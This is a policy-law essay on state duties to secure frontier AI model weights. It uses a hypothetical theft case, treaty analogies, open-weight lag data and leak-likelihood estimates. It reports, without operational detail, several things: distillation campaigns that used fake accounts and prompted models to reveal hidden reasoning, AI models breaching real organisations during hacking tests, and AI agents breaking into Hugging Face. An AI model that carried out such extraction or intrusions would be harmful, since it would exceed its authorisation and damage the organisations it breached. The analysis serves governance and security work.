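In these texts, whether a state has broken the duty depends mainly on what it knew or should have known, how serious the foreseeable harm was, what it was able to do, and whether it took reasonable measures.

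### A stolen model and a third state

Suppose a company in Norland leaves a copy of its best model on a test server with a default password. In January a researcher warns the company and the technology ministry, but neither acts. Norland has no law on protecting weights. In April a criminal gang copies the file. The company discovers the theft in May and tells the ministry, which tells nobody. In August the gang uses the model to disable hospital networks in another country, Estmark, and patients die.

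Neither the company nor the gang was acting for Norland, so Norland isn't responsible for the attack itself, though it may be responsible for its own inaction. The climate opinion draws the same distinction for polluters, since a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies as it should without their conduct being attributed to it. Estmark would complain that Norland had no adequate law, ignored a warning in January and kept silent from May.

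The researcher's message makes it easy to show that Norland knew. Without it, Estmark would have to show that Norland should have known. The International Law Commission judges what a state should have known by what a properly informed observer would have recognised, and it expects governments to look for dangerous activities. The general danger was public. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), for example, warns that someone could steal an advanced system and use it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But knowing that thieves want frontier models is different from knowing about one badly protected server. In *Corfu Channel* the Court refused to infer knowledge merely from a state's control of its territory, though it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence.

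Patients' deaths are serious enough to meet any threshold, but Estmark must also show that Norland could have foreseen this kind of harm before the theft. Norland could hardly call the attack unforeseeable if it had received results from the company's own tests showing that the model could break into well-defended networks. Estmark's case would be much weaker if the model was no better at hacking than software anyone could download.

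Norland was clearly able to act. International law sets a lower standard for poorer states, but Norland has a frontier AI industry, and changing a default password costs almost nothing. Under the climate opinion, states are expected to use readily available technology against a risk. The same reasoning wouldn't require Norland to guarantee that the company could stop an OC5 operation, which perhaps no government could do.

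The commission's articles also suggest what Norland should have done before January. They require a state to authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess their risks and monitor them. Norland could have required a licence to hold a frontier model's weights, made a security inspection a condition of the licence, and given inspectors power to suspend it. The articles also require authorisation for existing activities, so Norland couldn't have exempted models that companies had already trained. When the warning arrived, an inspector could have ordered the company to take the server offline that day.

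After the theft, Norland could still have made the model harder to use. Luo (2026) proposes that states exercise due diligence partly by regulating cloud and computing providers, which can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. A gang without its own chips would have to rent them. Norland could have asked domestic providers to look for an unknown customer running a model of that size, and asked other governments to do the same with their providers. This would not have stopped a gang with its own computers, and providers may be unable to read a customer's files if they are encrypted.

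### The thief's part in the damage

Norland can have broken its duty even if its failures caused none of the deaths. Causation matters when Estmark asks for compensation, because the climate opinion requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between a state's wrongful act and the injury.

Norland would reply that the missing law led to the deaths only through two crimes by the gang. That isn't a complete defence, because the Court has held that a state may still owe reparation when several causes combined to produce the damage. In *Corfu Channel*, it ordered Albania to pay about £844,000 after Albania failed to warn ships about mines, although it had not found that Albania laid them. A warning would probably have kept the ships away.

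Norland would rely on the Court's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. The Court held that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. But it awarded no money for that breach, because Bosnia hadn't shown with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide.

Estmark would therefore need to know how the gang got in. If the gang used the default password, an inspection would probably have prevented the theft. If it bribed an engineer who also had access to better-protected copies, securing the server might not have stopped the theft. Estmark must also show that the model mattered to the attack. If an open-weight model would have worked equally well, the patients might have died even without the theft.

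Norland's silence between May and August may be easier to connect to the deaths. With three months' notice, Estmark's hospitals could have repaired known faults and disconnected equipment that didn't need the internet. Norland could still argue that the hospitals wouldn't have known from a general warning which faults to repair.

### When a government has to warn others

The duty to warn has a broad basis in *Corfu Channel* and doesn't depend on pollution. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the duty followed partly from principles of humanity that are even stricter in peace than in war. If Norland's police had learned in July that the gang was preparing to attack hospitals in Estmark, I think Norland would have had to warn Estmark.

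Norland's duty is less clear if it knows only that the weights are gone. The International Law Commission says that a state must notify those likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay", which it defines as immediately on learning of it. But the rule covers only activities within the Commission's articles, and a leaked model could affect almost any country. Norland might reasonably ask whether it has to inform every government, including some that might try to buy the weights from the gang. A duty to report every frontier leak would need an agreement specifying who receives the notice and whether they may share it. The planned US–China incident channel could carry such notices if both governments counted theft as an incident.

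Governments have already settled the contents of a notice for nuclear accidents. Under a 1986 convention that followed the Chernobyl disaster, a state must report the time and place, the presumed cause, how the accident may develop and what protective measures it has taken. A leak notice could follow the same outline:

- when and where the thief took the weights, and which version of the model they belong to
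- what dangerous abilities the company's tests found
- whether the thief also took the code needed to run the model
- what signs in network traffic or on rented chips might reveal the model's use

The model's abilities are probably the most useful item to disclose, since other governments can't prepare for the attack without knowing what it can do. They would also be among the most embarrassing for the company to disclose.

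### Domestic laws and reasonable care

To decide what care was reasonable, a court would look partly at what governments already require. Under the climate opinion, non-binding rules and recommended technical norms can also help define due diligence. Estmark could cite the European Union's cybersecurity duty for the most powerful models and recent laws in American states.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, S.B. 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the act with New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's S.B. 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes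 signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish such frameworks. Norland, with no rule at all, would look careless by August 2026.

These measures are weaker evidence for any particular level of security. California requires a developer to describe its protection and follow that description, but a company could comply whether it chose SL2 or SL4. The OECD's guidance for AI, described in AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, uses "due diligence" to mean the checks that companies make on their own risks. The guidance might help a court decide what a careful company does, but it doesn't specify how strictly a government must supervise one.

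California's reporting rule would not have helped Estmark either. It requires a developer to report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if the theft results in death or injury. In the Norland case, a company subject to that rule might not have had to report the theft until August. If the company had concealed the theft until then, its government could not have warned neighbouring states.

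The American evidence may not last. The Council on Foreign Relations' *who is accountable when ai goes global* describes a White House plan to replace various state AI laws with federal legislation, but considers quick passage unlikely. International law treats a federation as one state, so the United States would have to answer for a careless laboratory in a U.S. state with no such law, even if California's were strict.

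Norland couldn't excuse itself by saying that it had applied its own law properly. Britain tried a similar defence after the American Civil War. A shipyard in Birkenhead had built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the American minister in London had warned the British government before the ship sailed. The *Alabama* then captured or destroyed more than 60 vessels. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission, the arbitrators replied that a neutral state must amend its laws when they are insufficient. In 1872 they awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships.

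The case resembles Norland's in that a government reacted too slowly to a warning about a private company and a third party did the damage. But Britain had agreed by treaty to the rules that the arbitrators applied, and the shipyard was a willing supplier, while Norland's company was robbed.

### Disagreement over cyberspace

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is the main attempt to apply due diligence to cyberspace. A group of experts published this restatement of international law in 2017 at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre. Under Rule 6, a state must take care that nobody uses its territory, or computer systems under its control, for operations that seriously harm other states and affect their rights. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

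These rules would help Estmark less than they seem to. The experts rejected a general duty to secure networks against future operations. If the gang had run the stolen model in a Norland data centre, Norland might have had to shut the model down in August, but the rules wouldn't have required Norland to secure the company's server in January. And if the gang attacked from a third country, only the theft of the model took place in Norland.

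Governments disagree even about this narrower duty. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, China and Russia recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. A later UN group added that states needn't monitor all online activity on their territory. Britain and Israel have said that state practice hasn't established a binding rule of due diligence specific to cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say that a binding duty exists. An article in Just Security says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop AI agents, including against misuse by non-state actors.

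Supporters can answer that *Corfu Channel* stated a general rule, which doesn't need a special version for each technology. That answer is fair when a government knows of an attack and does nothing, but it doesn't show that a government must impose security standards before any attack begins.

For that, supporters need the rules on preventing environmental harm, but the commission's articles cover only harm that follows from the physical nature of an activity. The commission gives the example of a weapons store, where an accidental explosion would count but someone's later use of the weapons in war would not. A gang's use of stolen weights looks much more like the use of those weapons in war.

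In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) try to avoid such limits by relying on human rights. They argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. If they are right, weight security could be one of the required measures. But states dispute how far human rights duties extend to people abroad. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also go further than the climate opinion by claiming that precaution is a general principle of international law. The opinion treats it as a guide to due diligence in environmental cases. Their argument also concerns extinction, and most leaks would do far less harm.

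Norland might add that it shouldn't have to treat the victim of a crime as the wrongdoer. States routinely require banks, airports and nuclear plants to protect themselves from criminals, so a duty to supervise the company wouldn't be unusual. But none of the classic cases involved harm that began with a theft from a negligent company. The closest private-company example in the commission's commentary is a 1986 accident at the Swiss firm Sandoz that polluted the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had regulated the industry inadequately, but the case didn't involve theft.

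Even where the duty applies, the standard of care can be uncertain in practice, as McIntyre notes in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*. Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that lawyers have not adequately worked out who should be responsible for AI harm across borders and who should pay for it. Estmark also might not get a hearing, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction.

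Existing law therefore provides much stronger support for a duty to warn of a known attack than for a duty to make companies reach a particular security level.

### Items that states must already secure

When governments wanted to prevent thefts of dangerous materials, they wrote the duty down, perhaps because they thought general law required too little or was merely too vague.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after Abdul Qadeer Khan publicly confessed to spreading nuclear technology. The resolution binds every UN member, including those that would never have signed a treaty, whereas the 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material and the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty bind only their parties. The 1980 convention's protection standards at first applied mainly to material in international transport, but a 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended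 them to storage and use within each country.

| Text | What it covers | What governments must do | After a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and related materials | Account for and secure them, and control borders and exports | No specific duty to warn other states |
| Nuclear material convention, as amended | Civilian nuclear material and facilities | Legislate, appoint a competent authority and protect against theft and sabotage | Inform states that appear to be concerned, as soon as possible |
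| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 11 | Conventional arms transferred between countries | Assess and reduce the risk that arms reach unauthorised users | Take appropriate measures, which may include alerting affected parties |

The amended nuclear convention is the best model for a weight security obligation. It makes the state responsible for the protection system but gives the licence holder the main responsibility for implementing it. It also calls for protection based on each state's current assessment of the threat, much as RAND defines each security level by the kind of attacker it should stop. Outside inspection of that protection is a separate matter. The convention excludes military material, and an AI agreement that copied this exclusion would leave out some of the most dangerous models.

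Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty is less useful. It would suit cases where a company sends weights to a data centre abroad and someone might divert them. It wouldn't have applied to the theft in Norland, because nobody had transferred the model to another country.

Security Council Resolution 1540 might already cover a few models. Its "related materials" include technology on national control lists that could be used to design biological weapons. If a state put the weights of a model that could help design such weapons on its export control list, a lawyer could argue that the state must also secure them. The United States briefly listed some closed weights under its January 2025 diffusion rule, which it later abandoned. But the Council was thinking of weapons technology, and applying the definition to a general-purpose model would stretch it. A government could also avoid the duty by leaving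 its models off the list.

### What a Resolution 1540 for weights would have to name

An agreement would have to define which models it covers. Resolution 1540 could rely on existing treaties and lists of dangerous materials, but states have no agreed list of dangerous models. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. The definition would also need to include altered copies. A thief could shrink a two-terabyte file to half a terabyte by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. The file would be different, but the model would keep most of its ability.

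It would also have to specify who may hold the weights. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Private companies build most frontier models, so a ban on non-state possession would outlaw the industry unless companies had such authority. A licence could give them that authority. Anyone who knowingly held covered weights without a licence would commit a crime, as would anyone who stole, sold or helped to move them.

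Open-weight models would need an exception, because governments can't license everyone who has already downloaded one. If the exception covered any model "available to the public", a gang could legalise stolen weights by posting them online. Limiting the exception to weights that the developer had lawfully released would prevent this, though governments would still struggle to act against thousands of people who downloaded the stolen weights.

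Resolution 1540 (2004) calls for "appropriate effective" measures and leaves each government to decide what those are. A version for weights could name a class of attacker that the measures must stop and cover weights held by governments, as the sample clause for a shared security standard does. It should also include a duty to warn, which the resolution lacks, with a contact point in each government and a short deadline.

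The Security Council could impose such a text on every country at once. It would first have to treat the spread of frontier weights as a threat to international peace, as it did for the spread of weapons of mass destruction in 2004. Nine of its fifteen members would have to vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members could vote against. The United States and China, which have most of the leading laboratories, could each veto it.

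## The case against binding weight security obligations

Governments have respectable reasons to refuse a binding duty to secure model weights. Guarding the best models may give only a few months' lead before anyone can download one as good. Rivals can copy much of a model's ability without taking its weights. Publishing weights also does a great deal of good, and a treaty meant to prevent leaks might end up restricting it. Some sceptics doubt that any AI treaty would restrain the states that most need it.

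### A few months' lead

The futility argument rests on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If so, a criminal gang that fails to steal a new closed model can download an equally capable open-weight one about four months later.

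Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. The test was lenient, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), so on scores alone it was at least five months behind.

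Open-weight models may be even more than six months behind closed ones. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But private testers often use Chinese models through outside hosts, which may run them badly and exaggerate the gap.

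A general score is also a poor measure of any particular danger. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (Z.ai). On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025, so the gap had narrowed.

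The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later figures suggest they had not matched it quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of 16 October.

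| Who measured | What | Open-weight models tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

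A model can rival the best on general benchmarks and still lag in dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks and made him look too confident. But when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model on offensive hacking, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

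### What the months are worth

The obvious reply is that a few months can matter a great deal. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair faults before attackers have anything comparable. Epoch's October work shows how much speed matters. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. I think this result supports both sides. Guarding closed weights would not have prevented it, since anyone can download GLM-5.3, but it also shows what attackers could do with a stronger model in the weeks before users install a repair.

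Security also renews a months-long lead over would-be thieves with every new model. The lead lasts only as long as laboratories keep their weights secure, and a leak would eliminate it. By Epoch's measure, it is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The published lags also understate what a thief can gain, because they are counted from the closed model's release, and its weights exist before then. Suppose Norland's company finishes training a model in January and starts selling access in April, and an open-weight equivalent appears in October. The published lag would be six months, but a gang that stole the weights in February would get eight months with a model nobody else could download, and one that stole them in August would get two.

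The futility argument is therefore a reason to limit how long the duty lasts, but not to abolish it. By October, Norland's company would be paying to guard a file that gives a thief almost nothing. The European code exempts models weaker than the best open-weight one, as did the abandoned American export rule, and the lag figures are the best argument for such an exemption. They are a weaker argument against building a secure data centre, because it can protect successive models.

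### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect security for a model's weights would not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu.

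The agencies alleged that the companies created fraudulent accounts and sent requests through resellers that hid the requests' origin. When one route closed, the operators switched automatically to another. They also prompted models to explain answers already given, in order to recover reasoning that the sellers keep hidden. By the middle of 2026, Zhipu alone had allegedly extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government directed them.

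Rozen and Vicens (2026) report in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the US accusations false and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless but defended distillation as "a common practice" that American companies use too, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

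The ministry has a point about the technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers distil their own models to make smaller ones and that OpenAI sells customers tools for doing so. The dispute is about whether the developer gave permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. The American companies treated this as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter and quite different from breaking in to steal weights. The public evidence also comes largely from the Chinese companies' competitors and a rival government, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

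How much distillation undermines weight security depends on why open-weight models keep up. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that their steady lag of a few months reflects a cycle of copying and release, and that without distillation the American lead might be far larger. I don't think the pattern proves this, because competitors who read the same research and train with fewer chips might also trail by a steady interval. Chinese competitors do have fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

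The institute's explanation supports the case for weight security better than the alternative does. If copying keeps the gap small, American companies could widen it by controlling how customers use their models, and each model with secured weights would then stay ahead for longer. But no security rule will slow Chinese researchers down if they are finding the same methods themselves.

### What distillation leaves behind

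A distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, can be much less capable than its source. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need those answers or that computing power, because the file contains everything the model learned.

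Distillation may spread a model's useful abilities faster than its dangerous ones, and Kimi K3 may be an example. According to the Manhattan Institute, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Kimi K3 matched American models on general tests but not at breaking into software, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. A plausible explanation is that companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and filter what gets through, so a copier collects few good examples of the most dangerous work. Someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals and use the abilities behind them, so theft spreads the useful and dangerous abilities at once.

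This is speculative, since Moonshot might have put less effort into hacking. But regardless of Kimi K3, nobody can distil a model they can't query. Some of the most capable models exist for months before their developers offer them to anyone, and some never go on sale. For those models, most of the defence is guarding the weights and the people inside the laboratory who have access to them.

Distillation is a poor reason to leave model weights unguarded. In their September advisory, the agencies suggest that companies quietly give altered answers to people they suspect of distillation, but The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected would have no way of knowing.

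### The value of open weights

Opponents of restrictions on open weights fear that a government worried about dangerous files will eventually restrict the people who publish them. Their arguments mostly don't concern theft.

AISI takes the risks of open-weight models seriously, but it also lists several benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study its inner workings. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. In AISI's simulated attacks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with a leading Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

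Open weights can help defenders too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Safeguards on closed models blocked the staff's requests for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, they completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, concludes that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

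In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. Support extends well beyond companies that give their models away. ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI among the opponents of a ban on publishing weights. OpenAI keeps its strongest weights secret, so a company can evidently oppose such a ban and still guard the weights it hasn't published.

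China supports open development in its diplomacy, and its companies have benefited from it. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Beijing would probably see a treaty restricting open releases as an attempt to take that market away.

The institute wants both security and openness, so its plan ties antitrust relief for American laboratories to scheduled releases of independently evaluated open-weight models. These models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. The institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. That range could also disappear as Chinese open-weight models improve, because American models would have to be more capable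 to compete and may eventually be too capable to pass the evaluation.

### Permitting release while punishing leaks

Such a treaty would let Norland's company publish a model's weights in June but put Norland in breach if poor security let someone steal them in May. On the face of it, this makes little sense, since the whole world ends up with the weights in both cases.

Whether it makes sense to require companies to secure weights they are free to release depends on the purpose of the requirement. If the purpose is to protect the company's property, the requirement makes sense, because owners may give away things that others may not steal. But then it is hard to see why Estmark, or any other treaty partner, should care. States would join such a treaty because a leak could endanger them, and a release could endanger them just as much. A treaty meant to prevent that danger can permit release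 only if something has first made the release less dangerous than a leak.

Testing is the main candidate for a reason to guard weights that a company may later publish. Suppose evaluators examine a model in March. If they find that it could help a novice make a pathogen, they forbid publication and the duty to guard the weights continues. If they find no such danger, the company may publish and the duty ends. A leak in February would have put the model into circulation before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. The duty to prevent leaks therefore protects the decision about release and serves the same purpose as the rule on publication.

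Approving models for open release works only if the evaluators are independent of the developer and able to refuse approval. They must test for the same dangers that justify securing the weights, and they must test with the model's refusals removed, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so a mistaken approval cannot be reversed.

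The permission should also cover only one exact version of a model, because a company might publish a small model while still needing to guard the larger one from which it was made. And permission must come before the weights get out. Otherwise a company that discovered a theft could announce a release the next day and pass off its government's breach as an intentional publication.

Even when the files are identical, a release also differs from a leak because the developer can give notice. It can tell hospitals and software companies what is coming and give them two months to repair known faults, which a thief won't do. A treaty could require such notice for models that evaluators consider borderline.

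I think a treaty that left out the testing would be incoherent, because a company that found security too expensive could escape the whole obligation by publishing its weights. Publication would be the cheapest way to comply and also the most dangerous. American policy in 2026 came close to leaving this gap, since the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly applied to certain closed models but not to open ones.

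Even a coherent treaty would be weak if non-members kept publishing models as capable as those its members had to guard.

### Doubts about any AI treaty

Some critics would object however well the rules fitted together. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that AI agreements will never bind illiberal states, because nations cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. In their view, the United States would comply and its industry would slow down, while its rivals would use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

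Critics doubt that anyone could check compliance, because monitoring an AI agreement would probably require deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which they think no competitor would grant. They also say that people disagree, even within one country, about what a "safe" or "aligned" model is. They cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding text on military AI as a reason for low expectations.

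These are strong objections to a halt on training or a limit on capabilities, which are closer to what McBride and Thierer had in mind. They apply less well to a duty to guard weights, because a country that complies protects its own models even if its rival cheats. Weight security is also easier to define than alignment, which people may never agree on. Whether an outsider could copy a file is a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to find.

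The objection about access still holds, because a state can't show that its security is good without letting someone inspect it. The worry about delay also holds, since a laboratory that ignored the rules would work faster than one that followed them.

McBride and Thierer warn that an accord limiting what AI systems can do might limit speech, which the First Amendment protects. This objection applies more to a ban on releasing weights than to a requirement to prevent their theft. A company would have little free-speech basis for objecting to an order to lock its server room, but it might well go to court if forbidden to publish its own weights. The ban on release, which makes the treaty coherent, is therefore also the rule most open to challenge in the United States.

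A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask why the duty should be international. If good security serves the national interest, the United States can require it by domestic law, without giving China a say in the rules or a right to inspect American laboratories. That would be quicker than negotiating an agreement, and it would protect American models from Chinese spies. But it would not prevent a criminal group from stealing an equally capable model from a Chinese laboratory. How much the United States should concede to reduce that risk depends on how likely such a theft is.

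## How likely frontier weights are to leak today

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from any of today's leading laboratories. Bengio and colleagues knew of none up to December 2025, and the break-ins that companies have disclosed since then involved things other than weights. Estimates of how secure the weights are therefore rest on indirect evidence, some of which comes from companies with a reason to downplay the risk or from people with a reason to stress it.

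### The public record

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of the companies' defences. The companies did not immediately comment. Alper's Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, notes that few thefts of weights have come to light.

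The Office of Senator Banks (2026) had already made a similar request. In April it released letters asking nine companies whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats. No company appears to have published an answer to either request.

The closest recent case to a weight theft was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered a break-in on 6 October and that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group seeking money. Later that month, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and intruders used it to reach datasets and other AI-related data. The first intruders had also reached some partially created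 models, according to *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), citing Bloomberg.

These were probably customers' adapted versions of open-weight models, since running such models is much of Fireworks' business. If so, the thieves gained little beyond what they could have downloaded. But frontier developers also rent computers from cloud providers, and a thief who breaks into a provider's machines may be able to steal a developer's weights without attacking the developer.

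In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. It attributes much of the models' apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, which suggests distillation. None of its five headline findings is about stolen weights. The report has a classified annex, though, so the committees may know of cases they can't describe publicly.

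### Why few known cases prove little

A theft becomes public only if someone notices it and discloses it. Both are unlikely when the thief is an intelligence service, because it can run a stolen model on its own computers and has no ransom to demand.

Victims often fail to notice even clumsy intruders. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations by mistake while the company was testing the models' hacking ability. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that two had detected nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The Next Web points out that the laboratories themselves disclosed every such incident that summer and that no regulator caught one.

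Suppose five laboratories each face a yearly chance *p* of having their weights stolen, and the public learns of any given theft with probability *d*. The chance that three years pass without a public case is (1 − *pd*)¹⁵, because five laboratories over three years make fifteen laboratory-years.

| Yearly chance of theft at each laboratory | No public case in three years, if 90% of thefts come out | No public case in three years, if 20% come out |
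|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 97% |
| 10% | 24% | 74% |

If most thefts became public, three years without a publicly known theft would be good evidence for the lower risk, because that outcome would be 3.6 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. If only a fifth become public, the ratio is about 1.3, and someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should hardly change their mind.

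The same weakness undermines confident claims that China already has the weights. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and amounted to a few lines of code, and that the people trying to steal them might be succeeding (reported in TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice*). He was talking about training methods, not weights, cited no specific theft, and was asking for government help at the time.

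American agencies have accused companies of using fake accounts to collect a model's answers for distillation. If the accusations are right, this is slight evidence that those companies didn't already have the model's weights, because with the weights they wouldn't have needed the fake accounts. An intelligence service might still have the weights and not share them.

### What developers claim for themselves

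Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it expects to stop. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities, defined a security standard called ASL-3. The standard was meant to withstand hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It was not meant to withstand a state that singled out Anthropic and built a new attack against it.

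Under the policy, Anthropic also promised to limit "basic" insider risk, which comes from people without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, including anyone who had lasting access to those systems or could request temporary access. The engineer who took the Norland company's weights would have been in the excluded group, as might some employees of the cloud companies whose machines run the model. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an insider with real access, so a laboratory could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

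Anthropic planned to strengthen protection when its models became more dangerous. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes one trigger as a model that could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. Because this kind of trigger depends on test results, the weights stay under the weaker protection if the tests miss a dangerous ability.

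OpenAI makes a broader claim with less detail. In an October 2026 statement, which Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) prints in full, the company wrote that it had designed its security programme to protect against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". It didn't say how large a state operation the programme could stop, or whether anyone outside the company had checked. OpenAI could truthfully say this without claiming that the programme would stop every such threat.

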